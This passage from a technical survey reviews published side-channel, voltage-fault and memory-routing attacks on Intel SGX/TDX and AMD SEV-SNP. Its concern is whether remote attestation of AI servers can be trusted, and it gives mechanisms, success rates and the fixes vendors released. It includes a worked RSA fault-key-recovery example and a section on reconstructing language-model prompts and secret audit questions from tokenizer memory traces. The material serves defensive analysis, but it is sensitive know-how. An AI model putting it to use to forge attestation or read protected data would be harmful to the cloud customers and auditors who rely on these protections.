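Intel repaired Foreshadow with new microcode, and operating systems and hypervisors also needed updates. The microcode clears the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. With hyper-threading, however, an attacker can run code on the same core while the enclave is running, and clearing the cache on exit doesn't stop this because the core's two threads share one L1 cache. Intel therefore made attestation report whether hyper-threading was on, and let verifiers decide whether to accept machines that had it on.

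Patches could not undo the theft of keys, so Intel also had to renew its credentials through TCB recovery. The update raised the CPU's security version number, which the processor uses to derive keys for enclaves. Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, explained that unpatched machines therefore cannot access private keys issued after the update. A verifier that requires the new version is protected against keys stolen under the old one. Anjuna argued that Foreshadow strengthened the case for SGX, because clients can use attestation to confirm that a server is patched.

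That argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the attestation status reflects the flaws attackers know about. Two years later, SGAxe (2020) again extracted SGX attestation keys, this time from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation service trusted. The attack used a newer flaw to push chosen data out of the L1 cache and into an internal buffer, where it could be sampled. This revealed the key that the quoting enclave uses to encrypt its attestation key for storage. The patches for Foreshadow did not prevent this, and a verifier who followed all of Intel's advice would have accepted the forged quotes.

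*SGX.Fail* (2022), a survey by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, examined how well the update process worked for real products. It found that machines kept their trusted status for months after their flaws were made public. Updates were slow to reach users and often required manual installation, so a strict verifier would have locked out many honest users. One of the products was Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private. The researchers enrolled a vulnerable machine and extracted the network's master decryption key. Every node held the same key, so this one machine was enough to expose all of the network's past private transactions. The loss was nearly as far-reaching as the loss of an attestation key would have been.

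Daniel Moghimi's Downfall (2023) exploited a different part of the processor. Intel chips have an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory, and when the processor was working ahead, this instruction could pass on leftover data from an internal buffer. The data could belong to another program, another virtual machine or an SGX enclave. Intel blocked the leak with a microcode update that slows some workloads. The fourth-generation Xeon processors, which introduced TDX, did not have the flaw.

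### SKYFALL and AMD's confidential VMs

AMD's processors have had similar problems. In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), which researchers from Microsoft and ETH Zurich had found by stress-testing the isolation between virtual machines, kernels and programs. According to The Hacker News, AMD said an attacker might in some cases infer another program's data from how long instructions take to run. AMD rated one flaw 5.6 out of 10 for severity.

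*SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, extends TSA to confidential VMs. The attack exploits a shortcut in the L1 data cache of AMD's processors. An address determines which set of the cache a piece of data belongs to, but the data can be in any of several slots in that set, called ways. To save time, the processor predicts the right way by comparing a micro-tag, a short hash of the address, and checks the full address afterward. Because the micro-tag is short, different addresses can share one, and the processor then briefly works with data from the wrong way.

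TSA exploited micro-tags made from virtual addresses, the addresses ordinary software uses. SKYFALL found that AMD's processors also compute micro-tags from physical addresses and from addresses internal to the CPU. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address of their own whose micro-tag matches that of data they aren't allowed to read.

The team also needed a way to get a VM's data into the cache and keep it there. When a confidential VM stops running, the processor saves the contents of its registers in protected memory, then loads them again when the VM resumes. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), if the hypervisor deliberately makes this restart fail, the processor leaves the part of the saved state it has already cached without the usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can then sample it.

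The researchers recovered a VM's saved registers and, from a test VM, a disk-encryption key. To make the key easier to capture, they changed the test VM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. An attacker could not do this to a customer's VM without changing its measurement, but the team says a real hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique for advancing a VM a little at a time, and wait for the key to appear. Encryption keys pass through registers whenever the CPU uses them, so in principle an attacker could also read the session keys with which the Nvidia driver encrypts GPU traffic, though none of the team's three attacks involved a GPU. The other two attacks recovered decrypted microcode patches and protected data from System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode that firmware uses.

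None of this gives the attacker AMD's attestation key, which belongs to the AMD Secure Processor. That processor has its own memory, whereas SKYFALL samples the cache of the main cores. A verifier can still trust a report about what a VM loaded, but should not assume the operator can't read the VM's secrets. Mior, an attack on SEV-SNP disclosed the same week, does produce false reports, by interfering with how SEV-SNP starts up.

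The team demonstrated SKYFALL on AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD's notice about TSA covered its Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs, which include third- and fourth-generation EPYC, so these are probably the main targets. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671 and lists a microcode fix dated August 12, 2026. It planned to send server makers the matching platform firmware in November, and fixes for embedded chips later. Customers have to get the update from their server's maker. Since AMD's attestation key depends on the microcode version, verifiers can eventually refuse unpatched machines. A verifier who did so on the day of disclosure would probably have rejected most machines, the same dilemma *SGX.Fail* described.

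### Single-stepping Intel TDX

Intel designed TDX to resist some of these attacks. The host cannot directly edit the tables that map a confidential VM's memory, and the TDX module tries to prevent single-stepping, in which a hypervisor interrupts a VM after every instruction. Single-stepping lets an attacker track a program closely enough to infer secrets that affect which instructions run, and it makes other measurements much less noisy, though it does not itself reveal data.

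For this defense, the module looked for suspiciously frequent interruptions and responded by letting the VM run for a random number of instructions. *TDXdown* (2024) defeated it by evading its detection. The paper also introduced a second method, StumbleStepping, which counts instructions even while the defense is active.

*TDXdown* tested both on ECDSA, a common digital signature scheme. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and someone who learns a few bits of that number for enough signatures can work out the private key. The code that shortened the secret number to the right length took a slightly different path depending on the number's value. This leaked 15 bits per signature with one 160-bit curve and up to 7 with some of the Brainpool curves. The researchers reconstructed private keys from these leaks. Code that always takes the same path would leak nothing this way. The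 reconstructed keys belonged to software inside the VM. *TDXdown* did not extract Intel's attestation key, which is in an SGX enclave.

Intel improved the defense in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, stopping all the single-stepping attacks then known. *TDXploit* (2025) made single-stepping possible again by using the attacker's own confidential VM to work out the defense's internal state and so predict its behavior. Its accuracy was above 99.99%, higher than it achieved with no defense.

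### How TDXRay reconstructed prompts

Attacks on signature code don't show clearly how much an operator could learn about AI work. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) investigates this with a tool that records which memory addresses a confidential VM accesses, but not their contents.

TDX lets a hypervisor block a VM's access to chosen pages of memory, which it needs to do for routine memory management. If the hypervisor blocks all but one page in a region, the VM stops whenever it touches another, and the processor reports that page to the hypervisor. This reveals which 4-kilobyte pages the VM accesses, and in what order. For finer detail, the researchers exploited the caches that the VM and the host share. A host that tries to read a VM's memory gets only zeros, but the time this takes depends on whether the VM has recently used that 64-byte line. Two other methods use special processor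 instructions to detect the VM's accesses without a precise timer, or to synchronize the measurements with what the VM is doing.

The target was the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into words and word fragments and converts each one into a number for the language model. Tokenizers usually run on the CPU. A typical one looks up each number in a large table in memory, so the addresses it reads depend on the text. If the tokenizer is public, the attacker knows how the table works and can match those addresses to pieces of text, then join the pieces to recover the prompt.

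Prompts reconstructed from a single trace were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Hornetz and colleagues ran these experiments on unmodified Linux VMs and found that three generations of Xeon processors with TDX were vulnerable. The test conditions favored the attack, with one virtual CPU per VM and fixed clock speeds. A busy server would presumably produce noisier traces, but the operator decides what else runs on it.

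Hornetz and colleagues point out on the project's website that Nvidia's protections don't prevent the leak, because it occurs before the prompt reaches the GPU. The attack doesn't give the operator model weights or an attestation key. But it could matter to an auditor who wants to test a model on the operator's machine with secret questions, since the operator might read the questions and learn to recognize the test.

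The researchers also recovered an encryption key from a version of AES that uses lookup tables, a standard benchmark for cache attacks. This result is less serious for most current encryption software, which uses the processor's built-in AES instructions and so avoids such tables.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel in November 2025, along with Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Intel replied in its notice *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own notice, classed the techniques as known behavior outside SEV-SNP's threat model and referred developers to existing best practices. Both positions are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they leave mitigation to whoever writes the tokenizer, who may never have thought of it as security software.

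As a repair, the researchers built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt is, and found the slowdown acceptable for Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They also suggest that a VM could watch for the unusual number of page faults and cache misses that the attack causes. A lasting solution would require Intel to change how its caches label data from different VMs. Until then, a verifier who wants to know whether prompts are safe from this attack has to check the VM's measurements to see whether it loaded the repaired tokenizer, because the machine's patch status doesn't show this.

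## Plundervolt and other voltage attacks

Fault injection makes a processor compute something wrong, whereas Foreshadow and its successors collected data that leaked while the processor computed correctly. An attacker who injects a fault can work backward from the wrong result to a secret, or exploit a security check that failed. Researchers had long injected faults into smartcards and other small devices using heat, laser light or brief changes in the power supply. In 2019, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues showed in *Plundervolt* that software could inject faults into Intel's SGX by lowering the processor's voltage.

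### How a wrong result reveals a key

In each cycle of a processor's clock, signals pass through chains of transistors and have to settle before the next tick, when the circuit stores the result. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages, so if the voltage is too low for the clock speed, some signals arrive late and the circuit stores wrong bits. Long chains fail first, which is probably why Murdock and colleagues could cause errors in multiplications but not in additions. If the voltage falls too far, the machine crashes, so an attacker has to find the narrow range of voltages that causes errors without a crash.

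Manufacturers could leave a wide safety margin, but this would be expensive, because power consumption grows with the square of the voltage:

power ∝ frequency × voltage²

Processors therefore constantly adjust their voltage to stay close to the lowest safe level. This requires a mechanism for controlling the voltage, which an attacker may also be able to use.

A classic fault attack recovers the private key from a faulty RSA signature. An RSA key starts from two secret primes, p and q, whose product n is public. To sign a message x, the signer computes y = x^d mod n, where d is the private key. Anyone can verify the signature by using the public exponent e to check that y^e mod n equals x. Signing with large numbers is slow, so software often uses the Chinese remainder theorem (CRT) to speed it up. It computes the signature modulo p and modulo q, then combines the results, which is about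 four times faster.

Suppose p = 5 and q = 11, so n = 55, with e = 3 and d = 27. To sign the message 2, the software computes:

2^27 mod 5 = 3

2^27 mod 11 = 7

The signature is 18, the only number below 55 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11. It passes the check because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

Now suppose a fault changes the first result from 3 to 4. The software combines 4 and 7 and outputs 29. This signature is wrong modulo 5 but still right modulo 11, so 29³ − 2 must be a multiple of 11 and not of 5. The attacker knows the message and the public key, and computes the greatest common divisor (gcd):

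gcd(29³ − 2, 55) = gcd(24,387, 55) = 11

Dividing 55 by 11 gives the other prime, 5, and with both primes the attacker can compute d. The same method works on a real key. Factoring a 2,048-bit n directly is infeasible for ordinary computers, but computing a gcd takes almost no time. Any fault works as long as it affects only one of the two halves. Some encryption libraries defend against this attack by checking each signature before releasing it.

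### Plundervolt

Intel's Core processors had an undocumented register that let the operating system lower the voltage. Gamers and laptop owners used it to reduce heat and power consumption. SGX is supposed to protect an enclave from the operating system, but a lower voltage set outside the enclave stayed in force while the enclave ran. The resulting errors occurred inside the processor, where SGX's memory protection could not catch them. The hardware then encrypted and authenticated the wrong values as if they were correct.

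Murdock and colleagues found that briefly lowering the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts was enough to cause faults, with the exact amount depending on the chip, its speed and its temperature. They recovered a full 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty result. They also recovered a 128-bit AES key from an enclave that used the processor's built-in AES instructions, which resist cache attacks such as TDXRay but not faults. This took a couple of minutes, including the time to calculate the key.

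The attack also worked on code unrelated to encryption. Programs multiply to find where an item in a list is stored. In one test, an enclave kept a list of approved software authors. Although the enclave's code had no bug, a faulty multiplication made it look for an entry outside its own memory, where the researchers had put a false one.

For a remote verifier, Plundervolt was less damaging than Foreshadow, because the researchers did not extract an attestation key. They did cause errors in the instructions SGX uses to derive keys and authenticate reports between enclaves, but such errors normally just make attestation fail. The researchers suggested that wrongly derived keys might reveal something about the processor's permanent secret, but left this to future work. A separate team reported similar results in *V0LTpwn* (2019). Their attack also put a heavy load on the processor core's other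 thread to raise the temperature and make faults more likely.

Intel released fixes in December 2019 that, according to The Hacker News (2019), locked the voltage to its default settings. A BIOS update turned off the software interface for changing voltage at boot, and a microcode update made attestation show whether the interface was off. Intel also renewed its keys, so that a machine's keys depend on whether the interface is on. If an operator leaves it on, a verifier who uses Intel's attestation service sees the status "CONFIGURATION NEEDED".

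The second part matters because the operator controls the BIOS. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) found that two of three test machines still allowed software to lower the voltage even with the latest BIOS. A verifier who ignored the status would have trusted those machines.

### Voltage attacks on servers

No one has shown that Plundervolt itself works on the servers that host AI accelerators. Murdock and colleagues concluded that it affected all desktop and laptop Core processors with SGX from the Skylake generation onward. They also tried one Xeon server processor, an older model without SGX, but writing to the register that Plundervolt uses did not change its voltage.

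On some servers, however, attackers can change the CPU's voltage another way. Server motherboards usually include a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the machine remotely, even when the main CPU is off. On some boards, this controller shares a connection with the voltage regulator, the chip that supplies the CPU's power. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) used this connection to lower the voltage of a Xeon E3 on a Supermicro board. The attack required administrator privileges on the host but no physical access. In 253 trials over about nine hours, it caused 194 faults in an enclave's RSA signatures, and 66 of these revealed the private key.

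Intel's fix did not stop PMFault, because the attack did not use the interface that Intel had disabled. Attestation does not reveal the attack either, since SGX measures neither the management controller's firmware nor the board's wiring. A fully patched machine could correctly report that software voltage control was off while its operator lowered the voltage another way. Chen and Oswald recommended protecting cryptographic code in enclaves, including the quoting enclave, against faults. A fault that exposed the quoting enclave's attestation key would undermine TDX quotes too, though Chen and Oswald did not try to expose it.

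Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said it was looking into fixes for the affected generation of boards. Intel checked its own server boards, found them unaffected, and did not comment on what the attack meant for SGX. A newer Supermicro board with two Xeon Gold 6330 processors resisted the attack. It accepted only signed firmware for the management controller and filtered the commands the controller could pass on. This is encouraging for cloud customers, but the protection is in the board, which an owner can choose or modify. Neither *Plundervolt* nor *PMFault* tested a processor with TDX.

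### VoltPillager

An owner who can open the case can change the CPU's voltage without a software interface. On the machines that Chen and colleagues tested, the CPU requests its voltage from the regulator over a few wires on the motherboard. The messages carry no cryptographic authentication, so the regulator cannot verify that they came from the CPU. Chen and colleagues built a device for about $30 that connects to two of these wires and sends its own requests.

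The attack worked on fully patched machines with seventh- and ninth-generation Core processors, including one on which Intel's fix had turned off software control of the voltage. It recovered RSA keys from enclaves. It also caused a type of fault the researchers had not seen before, in which the processor briefly delayed a write to memory. For example, if a program had just corrected a value that was too large, the next instruction could still read the old one, and the program might then write past the end of a list.

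Chen and colleagues reported the attack in March 2020. Intel replied in May that opening the case to tamper with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. AMD and Intel have generally taken this position on physical attacks. But Chen and colleagues pointed out that cloud companies and researchers had widely described SGX as protection against a cloud provider, which has physical access to every server.

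Authenticating the messages would not solve the problem, because someone with physical access to the board could still replace the voltage regulator or interfere with its output. Chen and colleagues suggest that the CPU could monitor its own supply and stop when the voltage drops too low, or run critical calculations twice and compare the results. Either defense would need new hardware to protect enclaves in general, although a developer can write an individual enclave to repeat its most sensitive calculations.

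Intel's fix for Plundervolt helped against an intruder who had taken over the operating system remotely. It did much less against the machine's owner, who can attach a device to the board without changing the "UpToDate" status.

### The voltage attack on AMD's secure processor

On AMD's chips, the most valuable target is the AMD Secure Processor, which signs SEV-SNP's attestation reports. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes an attack on it during startup. The secure processor first runs permanent code that AMD builds into the chip. This code loads a public key from a separate memory chip on the motherboard, checks that the key is AMD's, and then uses it to check the signatures on other firmware. A brief drop in voltage during the key check could make the processor accept the attackers' key and then run any firmware they had signed.

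With the best settings the researchers found, the voltage drop worked only once in every 500 to 800 attempts, but their equipment could restart the machine and try again automatically. Achieving a success took an average of 13.5 minutes on a first-generation EPYC chip (Zen 1) and 46.5 minutes on a third-generation one (Zen 3). The equipment cost about $42 and fit inside a normal server case. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours.

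The attack worked on all three generations that supported SEV at the time. Zen 3 was the first to support SEV-SNP, the version that Nvidia recommends for hosts of its confidential GPUs, and AMD had designed its attestation key, the VCEK, to limit the damage from compromised firmware. For each firmware component, the secure processor in effect computes:

secret for version v = SHA-384 applied 255 − v times to the starting secret

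Firmware at version 10 receives a secret that the processor has hashed 245 times. It can hash this once more to get the secret for version 9, but it cannot reverse a hash to get the one for version 11. This protects the secrets of newer versions as long as only AMD can sign firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels could sign their own, so they labeled it version 255. The processor then applied no hashes and provided the starting secret. From this they derived the chip's attestation keys for every combination of versions, including versions AMD had not yet released. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the extracted keys, so that anyone could check the signatures against AMD's key servers.

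An operator could use the attack to load modified firmware on the server that hosts a customer's VM and decrypt the VM's memory, while its attestation reports still pass. They could also buy any vulnerable EPYC chip, extract its secrets in private, and use them to forge reports for software running somewhere else. This second use is worse for a verifier because the attacker never has to touch the server that runs the software. A firmware update would not help, since the attacker can also compute the updated key.

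AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed making the key depend on a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Malicious firmware would then receive only a key that identified it as not AMD's. But every update, even a trivial one, would change the key, and a machine could no longer attest as an older version, which SEV-SNP currently allows.

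### Whether newer server CPUs resist

Five years later, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the same secret from AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, called Milan, using only software and no physical access. The first of the attack's two stages exploits the way Milan checks encrypted firmware. The secure processor verifies the signature on the encrypted firmware but never checks the decrypted result, so someone who tampers with the decryption key can turn genuine firmware into different instructions.

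AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and raised the firmware's version number in response. An attacker could still go back to the old firmware, but the chain of hashes should have kept them from getting the newer keys. Shen and Qin's second stage gets around this by recovering the chip's secret, which is stored in fuses that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. The attacker sets a fuse to 1 and restarts the chip. If the attestation key changes, the fuse was 0 before; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits gives the attacker a copy of the secret, though it overwrites the original in the chip.

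AMD published a notice about the first stage in May 2026, but told Shen and Qin that the second stage needed no action because it depended on a vulnerability that was already public. But AMD's answer to that earlier vulnerability relied on the chain of hashes, which the second stage defeats, and AMD cannot change the permanent code in chips it has already sold. A verifier who suspects the operator should probably reject every report from a Milan chip, whatever firmware version the report shows. This is practical because each generation of AMD processors has its own root key.

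It is less clear whether later chips are vulnerable. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the first stage of Shen and Qin's attack. Their review of earlier work mentions voltage attacks on the secure processor only for Zen 1 through Zen 3, but a lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the newer chips would resist one. Chen and Oswald cite a 2022 white paper in which Intel presented continuous voltage monitoring for critical parts of its systems, which should make these attacks harder. Buhren and Krachenfels caution that a given detector might miss some voltage drops, and that electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without any change to the power supply. Before relying on these chips to resist attacks by their owner, a verifier would want to see results from laboratories that had tried both voltage and electromagnetic attacks on the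 exact models in use.

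## Fabricked, Mior and other takeovers of AMD confidential VMs

An attacker can make AMD's secure processor sign a false report without breaking into the processor. It keeps important records in the server's ordinary memory, so someone who controls how its reads and writes reach that memory can change what it signs. Between April and November 2026, a group at ETH Zurich published four attacks on SEV-SNP that work this way: Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior. All four run as software on the host and work on AMD's Zen 5 server chips.

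### The Reverse Map Table

SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table (RMP) to block writes to a memory page from anyone but its owner. The table records each page's owner and the address where the page should appear in the owner's memory, so the CPU can also stop a VM from using a page that the hypervisor has put at the wrong address. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) also checks the table, and lets devices reach only pages that belong to the hypervisor.

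AMD's memory encryption does not ensure that the data a VM reads is the latest version, so SEV-SNP depends on this table to stop the host from replaying old data. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains that a hypervisor that cannot write to a VM's pages cannot put old ciphertext back into them.

The RMP is also in main memory, and the hypervisor can write to all of it until SEV-SNP starts. During startup, the secure processor fills in the table, including the entries that protect the pages holding the table itself. After that, the hypervisor should no longer be able to change it. If the secure processor's writes never reach the table and nothing detects the failure, the hypervisor can keep rewriting the table and so change the recorded owner of any page.

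The guest context page is especially valuable. The secure processor keeps one for each confidential VM, with the VM's measurement and the settings the customer chose at launch. It encrypts the page, but only the RMP prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

### Earlier attacks on SEV-SNP

CacheWarp (2024) used a CPU instruction that empties the cache without saving changed data to memory. The VM lost its latest writes, so its memory returned to an earlier state. This is a replay attack that doesn't touch the RMP. Heracles (2025) exploited a function that moves a VM's pages at the hypervisor's request. The same data encrypts differently at different addresses, but moving pages let the attacker get around this protection and learn about the data from the ciphertext.

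CVE-2024-56161, which AMD disclosed in February 2025, was a flaw in how its CPUs check microcode signatures. It let an attacker with administrator privileges on the host load their own microcode. Microcode has higher privileges than the hypervisor on AMD's chips, and according to Giersfeld and colleagues, it can make some changes to the RMP that the hypervisor cannot.

RMPocalypse (2025) was the first ETH Zurich attack on the table's initialization. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes a race condition in which the main CPU cores could still control parts of the table while the secure processor was filling it in. AMD reproduced the problem and released fixes under CVE-2025-0033, according to server maker MiTAC Computing's *security center*.

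### Fabricked

An EPYC processor consists of several pieces of silicon, which AMD connects with a network called the Infinity Fabric. Every memory request from a CPU core, a device or the secure processor crosses this network. Routing rules determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device. At boot, the secure processor sets the rules for memory and locks them. The BIOS then sets the rules for devices, since the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has. The BIOS is supposed to request that the secure processor lock these rules too.

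AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS, but Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, found that SEV-SNP depended on it in two ways. They modified a BIOS so that it never requested the lock, and the secure processor started SEV-SNP without checking. The missing lock was harmful because the device rules also affect the secure processor. A CPU core's memory requests ignore these rules, but the network checks the secure processor's requests against them first and sends a request to memory only if no device rule matches. The researchers could not determine whether this behavior was a hardware bug or intentional.

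The attack adds a device rule that covers the RMP's addresses but has no real destination. The hypervisor then has the secure processor start SEV-SNP. The secure processor's writes never reach the table, but startup finishes without an error, and the hypervisor removes the rule. The RMP still holds what the hypervisor put there beforehand, including entries that let the hypervisor keep changing it.

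Schlüter and colleagues used this to read and alter the memory of a VM that had already passed attestation. SEV-SNP has a debug mode, in which the secure processor decrypts or changes a VM's memory on the hypervisor's command. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, so a customer would normally refuse a VM that has it on. The researchers waited until attestation was over, then overwrote the 16-byte encrypted block that contains the debug setting. They couldn't choose what the new ciphertext would decrypt to, but the setting is a single bit, so a random block turns it on half the time, and they could retry until it did. Over 1,006 runs, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and never more than 21 attempts. The VM cannot detect the failed attempts.

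They also forged attestation reports. They started an approved VM and saved its measurement from its guest context page. Then they started a VM with different software and, just before it requested a report, wrote the saved measurement into the new VM's guest context page, so the secure processor signed a report that described the approved software. This worked every time. BadRAM, an earlier attack that used a tampered memory module, had forged reports in a similar way.

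The team tested on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, and had no suitable motherboard for testing Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) assigns the flaw CVE-2025-54510 and describes it as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists fixes for third- and fourth-generation EPYC chips. AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but none of confidentiality. That seems too low, because debug mode exposes everything in the VM's memory.

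Some motherboards accept only firmware that their maker has signed, which would stop an intruder from installing a modified BIOS. SEV-SNP doesn't check for this protection, and large cloud companies often design their own boards, so this protection does little against an operator.

### BreakFAST and Staleus

The next two attacks do not need a modified BIOS. Control of the hypervisor is enough.

BreakFAST targets the part of the Infinity Fabric that configures the chip's components, from memory controllers to the IOMMU. Only the secure processor may change all of these settings. But the hypervisor can choose the addresses at which certain small components appear, and Giersfeld and colleagues moved one so that it overlapped with the memory of a VM they controlled. They then requested a routine operation on that memory, and the secure processor wrote their data to the component instead. Security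 researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because the secure processor uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

One of these components provides a movable window onto the chip's configuration. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), a summary on the group's website, explains that one misdirected write positions the window and a second changes the setting behind it. (XCA stands for interconnect corruption attacks, the group's name for the whole class.) The researchers used this to turn off the IOMMU's SEV-SNP checks. Any device with direct memory access could then read and write a confidential VM's memory. They forged attestation and turned on debug mode on both Zen 4 and Zen 5. Both attacks succeeded every time, in 1 to 25 milliseconds.

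AMD (2026) assigns two identifiers, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, and rates the second 8.5 for severity. It warns that the second flaw might let an attacker run code on the secure processor. That would go further than the researchers demonstrated and might expose the attestation key. BreakFAST also suggests a risk to direct device assignment, which will rely on the IOMMU.

Staleus exploits caching. A CPU core's cache often holds a newer version of some data than main memory does, and the hardware normally gives every component the newest version. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), a hypervisor could turn this off for the secure processor. The secure processor then read outdated data from memory, and older copies in a CPU core's cache could later overwrite the data it wrote. This let the hypervisor falsify the guest context page and turn on debug mode, again on Zen 4 and Zen 5.

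AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard this flaw is to exploit. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, which covers it as CVE-2025-54509, rates its severity 4.0 and says that exploiting it in practice depends on a precisely timed race condition. XCA reports a success rate of 100%. Both may be right, since a hypervisor has a lot of control over timing, but a verifier should plan around the success rate.

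### Mior

Mior is a separate attack that also targets the RMP's initialization, and AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop it. Mior sends the secure processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked discarded them. The Hacker News reports that the researchers used a card because they believe the secure processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return what it received. The check passes, but part of the real table remains uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table.

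The team then turned on debug mode for a VM that had it disabled, and read and wrote the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless one. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding enabled. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

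Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls it a software-only attack, which is fair for an AI server because it already has graphics cards. A GPU in confidential mode presumably could not be used for the attack, but the operator decides when to turn that mode on, and SEV-SNP starts before any confidential VM does. The team tested one EPYC 9135 and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

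Mior is probably not the last of these attacks. XCA argues that AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for performance, when everyone trusted the BIOS and the hypervisor, and that its configuration involves too many interacting components to test exhaustively. Intel's TDX also treats the BIOS as untrusted, but it checks the configuration with Intel-signed code and microcode on the main CPU cores. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first but gave up because this mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. Google reviewed it and found no weakness, but also complained about the lack of documentation. The absence of published attacks of this type on TDX is therefore only modest evidence that TDX resists them.

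### BadAML

BadAML (2025) attacks a virtual machine through its ACPI tables, which the host supplies at boot to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The tables can include small programs in a language called AML, which the guest's kernel runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that these programs can read and write any of the VM's physical memory, including its private encrypted pages. The RMP doesn't block this access, because it comes from the VM itself. The attack doesn't exploit a flaw in AMD's hardware, and the report that the verifier receives is genuine. The German company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with SEV-SNP.

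Whether a verifier can detect BadAML depends on what the VM's firmware measures. Intel's firmware for TDX includes the tables in a measurement register if the provider configures it correctly. On Google Cloud, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the tables arrive through an unmeasured channel and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. Google signs measurements of its firmware, but these are of limited use if the host can supply unsigned code separately. A single insider with the right privileges could carry out the attack, which would leave less evidence than attaching a device to a server.

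No firmware update from AMD would solve this. The guest's software has to measure the tables, restrict what the programs in them can access, or ignore the tables, and the verifier has to know which of these the guest does.

### Telling a patched host from an unpatched one

AMD's own flaws are easier to deal with because the company can fix them in firmware. It released most of the fixes before the attacks became public.

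| Attack | What the attacker must control | Confirmed on | AMD's fixes for EPYC servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Zen 5 | SEV firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

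A verifier can use version numbers to reject unpatched machines, even when the attacker can forge measurements. In the demonstrated attacks, the attacker changes a record in memory but never obtains the attestation key. The secure processor still signs with the VCEK, which it derives from the versions of the firmware it is actually running. A forged report from an unpatched machine therefore shows that the machine is unpatched. This does not hold for Milan chips, because of Shen and Qin's attack.

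For Fabricked, AMD lists the minimum SEV-SNP firmware version that an attestation report should show: 29 on third-generation EPYC chips, 28 on the fourth generation and 5 on the fifth. On third-generation chips, the verifier must also check a separate "mitigation bit".

The other fixes are harder to confirm. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's summary, records the minimum versions that AMD first published for BreakFAST. For EPYC 8004 chips, the minimum applied to the secure processor's bootloader, a different component from the one AMD lists for Fabricked. AMD removed these values from its notice on September 24, 2026, without explanation, and it lists none for Staleus. The fixes for all three attacks came in the same firmware packages, so a server that installed the whole package should have them all, but a remote verifier who checks only the Fabricked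 number cannot be sure. For a physical attack on the secure processor, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* tells verifiers to look for a "platform info bit" instead of a version.

The timing of disclosure is also a problem. AMD sent the Fabricked fix to server makers by mid-December 2025 but published its notice in April 2026, so for about four months customers had no public reason to insist on the new version. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers need early warning to install patches, even though confidential computing treats those providers as possible attackers. Mior became public before AMD had sent out all the planned firmware, so strict verifiers faced the same dilemma as they did with SKYFALL.

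### What the GPU would still report

If an operator captured a VM with one of these attacks, the attached GPU's attestation report would not change, because the report doesn't cover the VM and the GPU can't check the host's RMP. The report would still accurately show that the GPU was running approved firmware in confidential mode.

If a regulator requires valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU, an operator with a forged measurement could satisfy the regulator while running a different program on the GPU. Alternatively, the operator could start the approved VM, let it pass attestation with a genuine measurement, and use debug mode to take it over afterward. The operator would then have everything the VM holds for the GPU, including the session keys.

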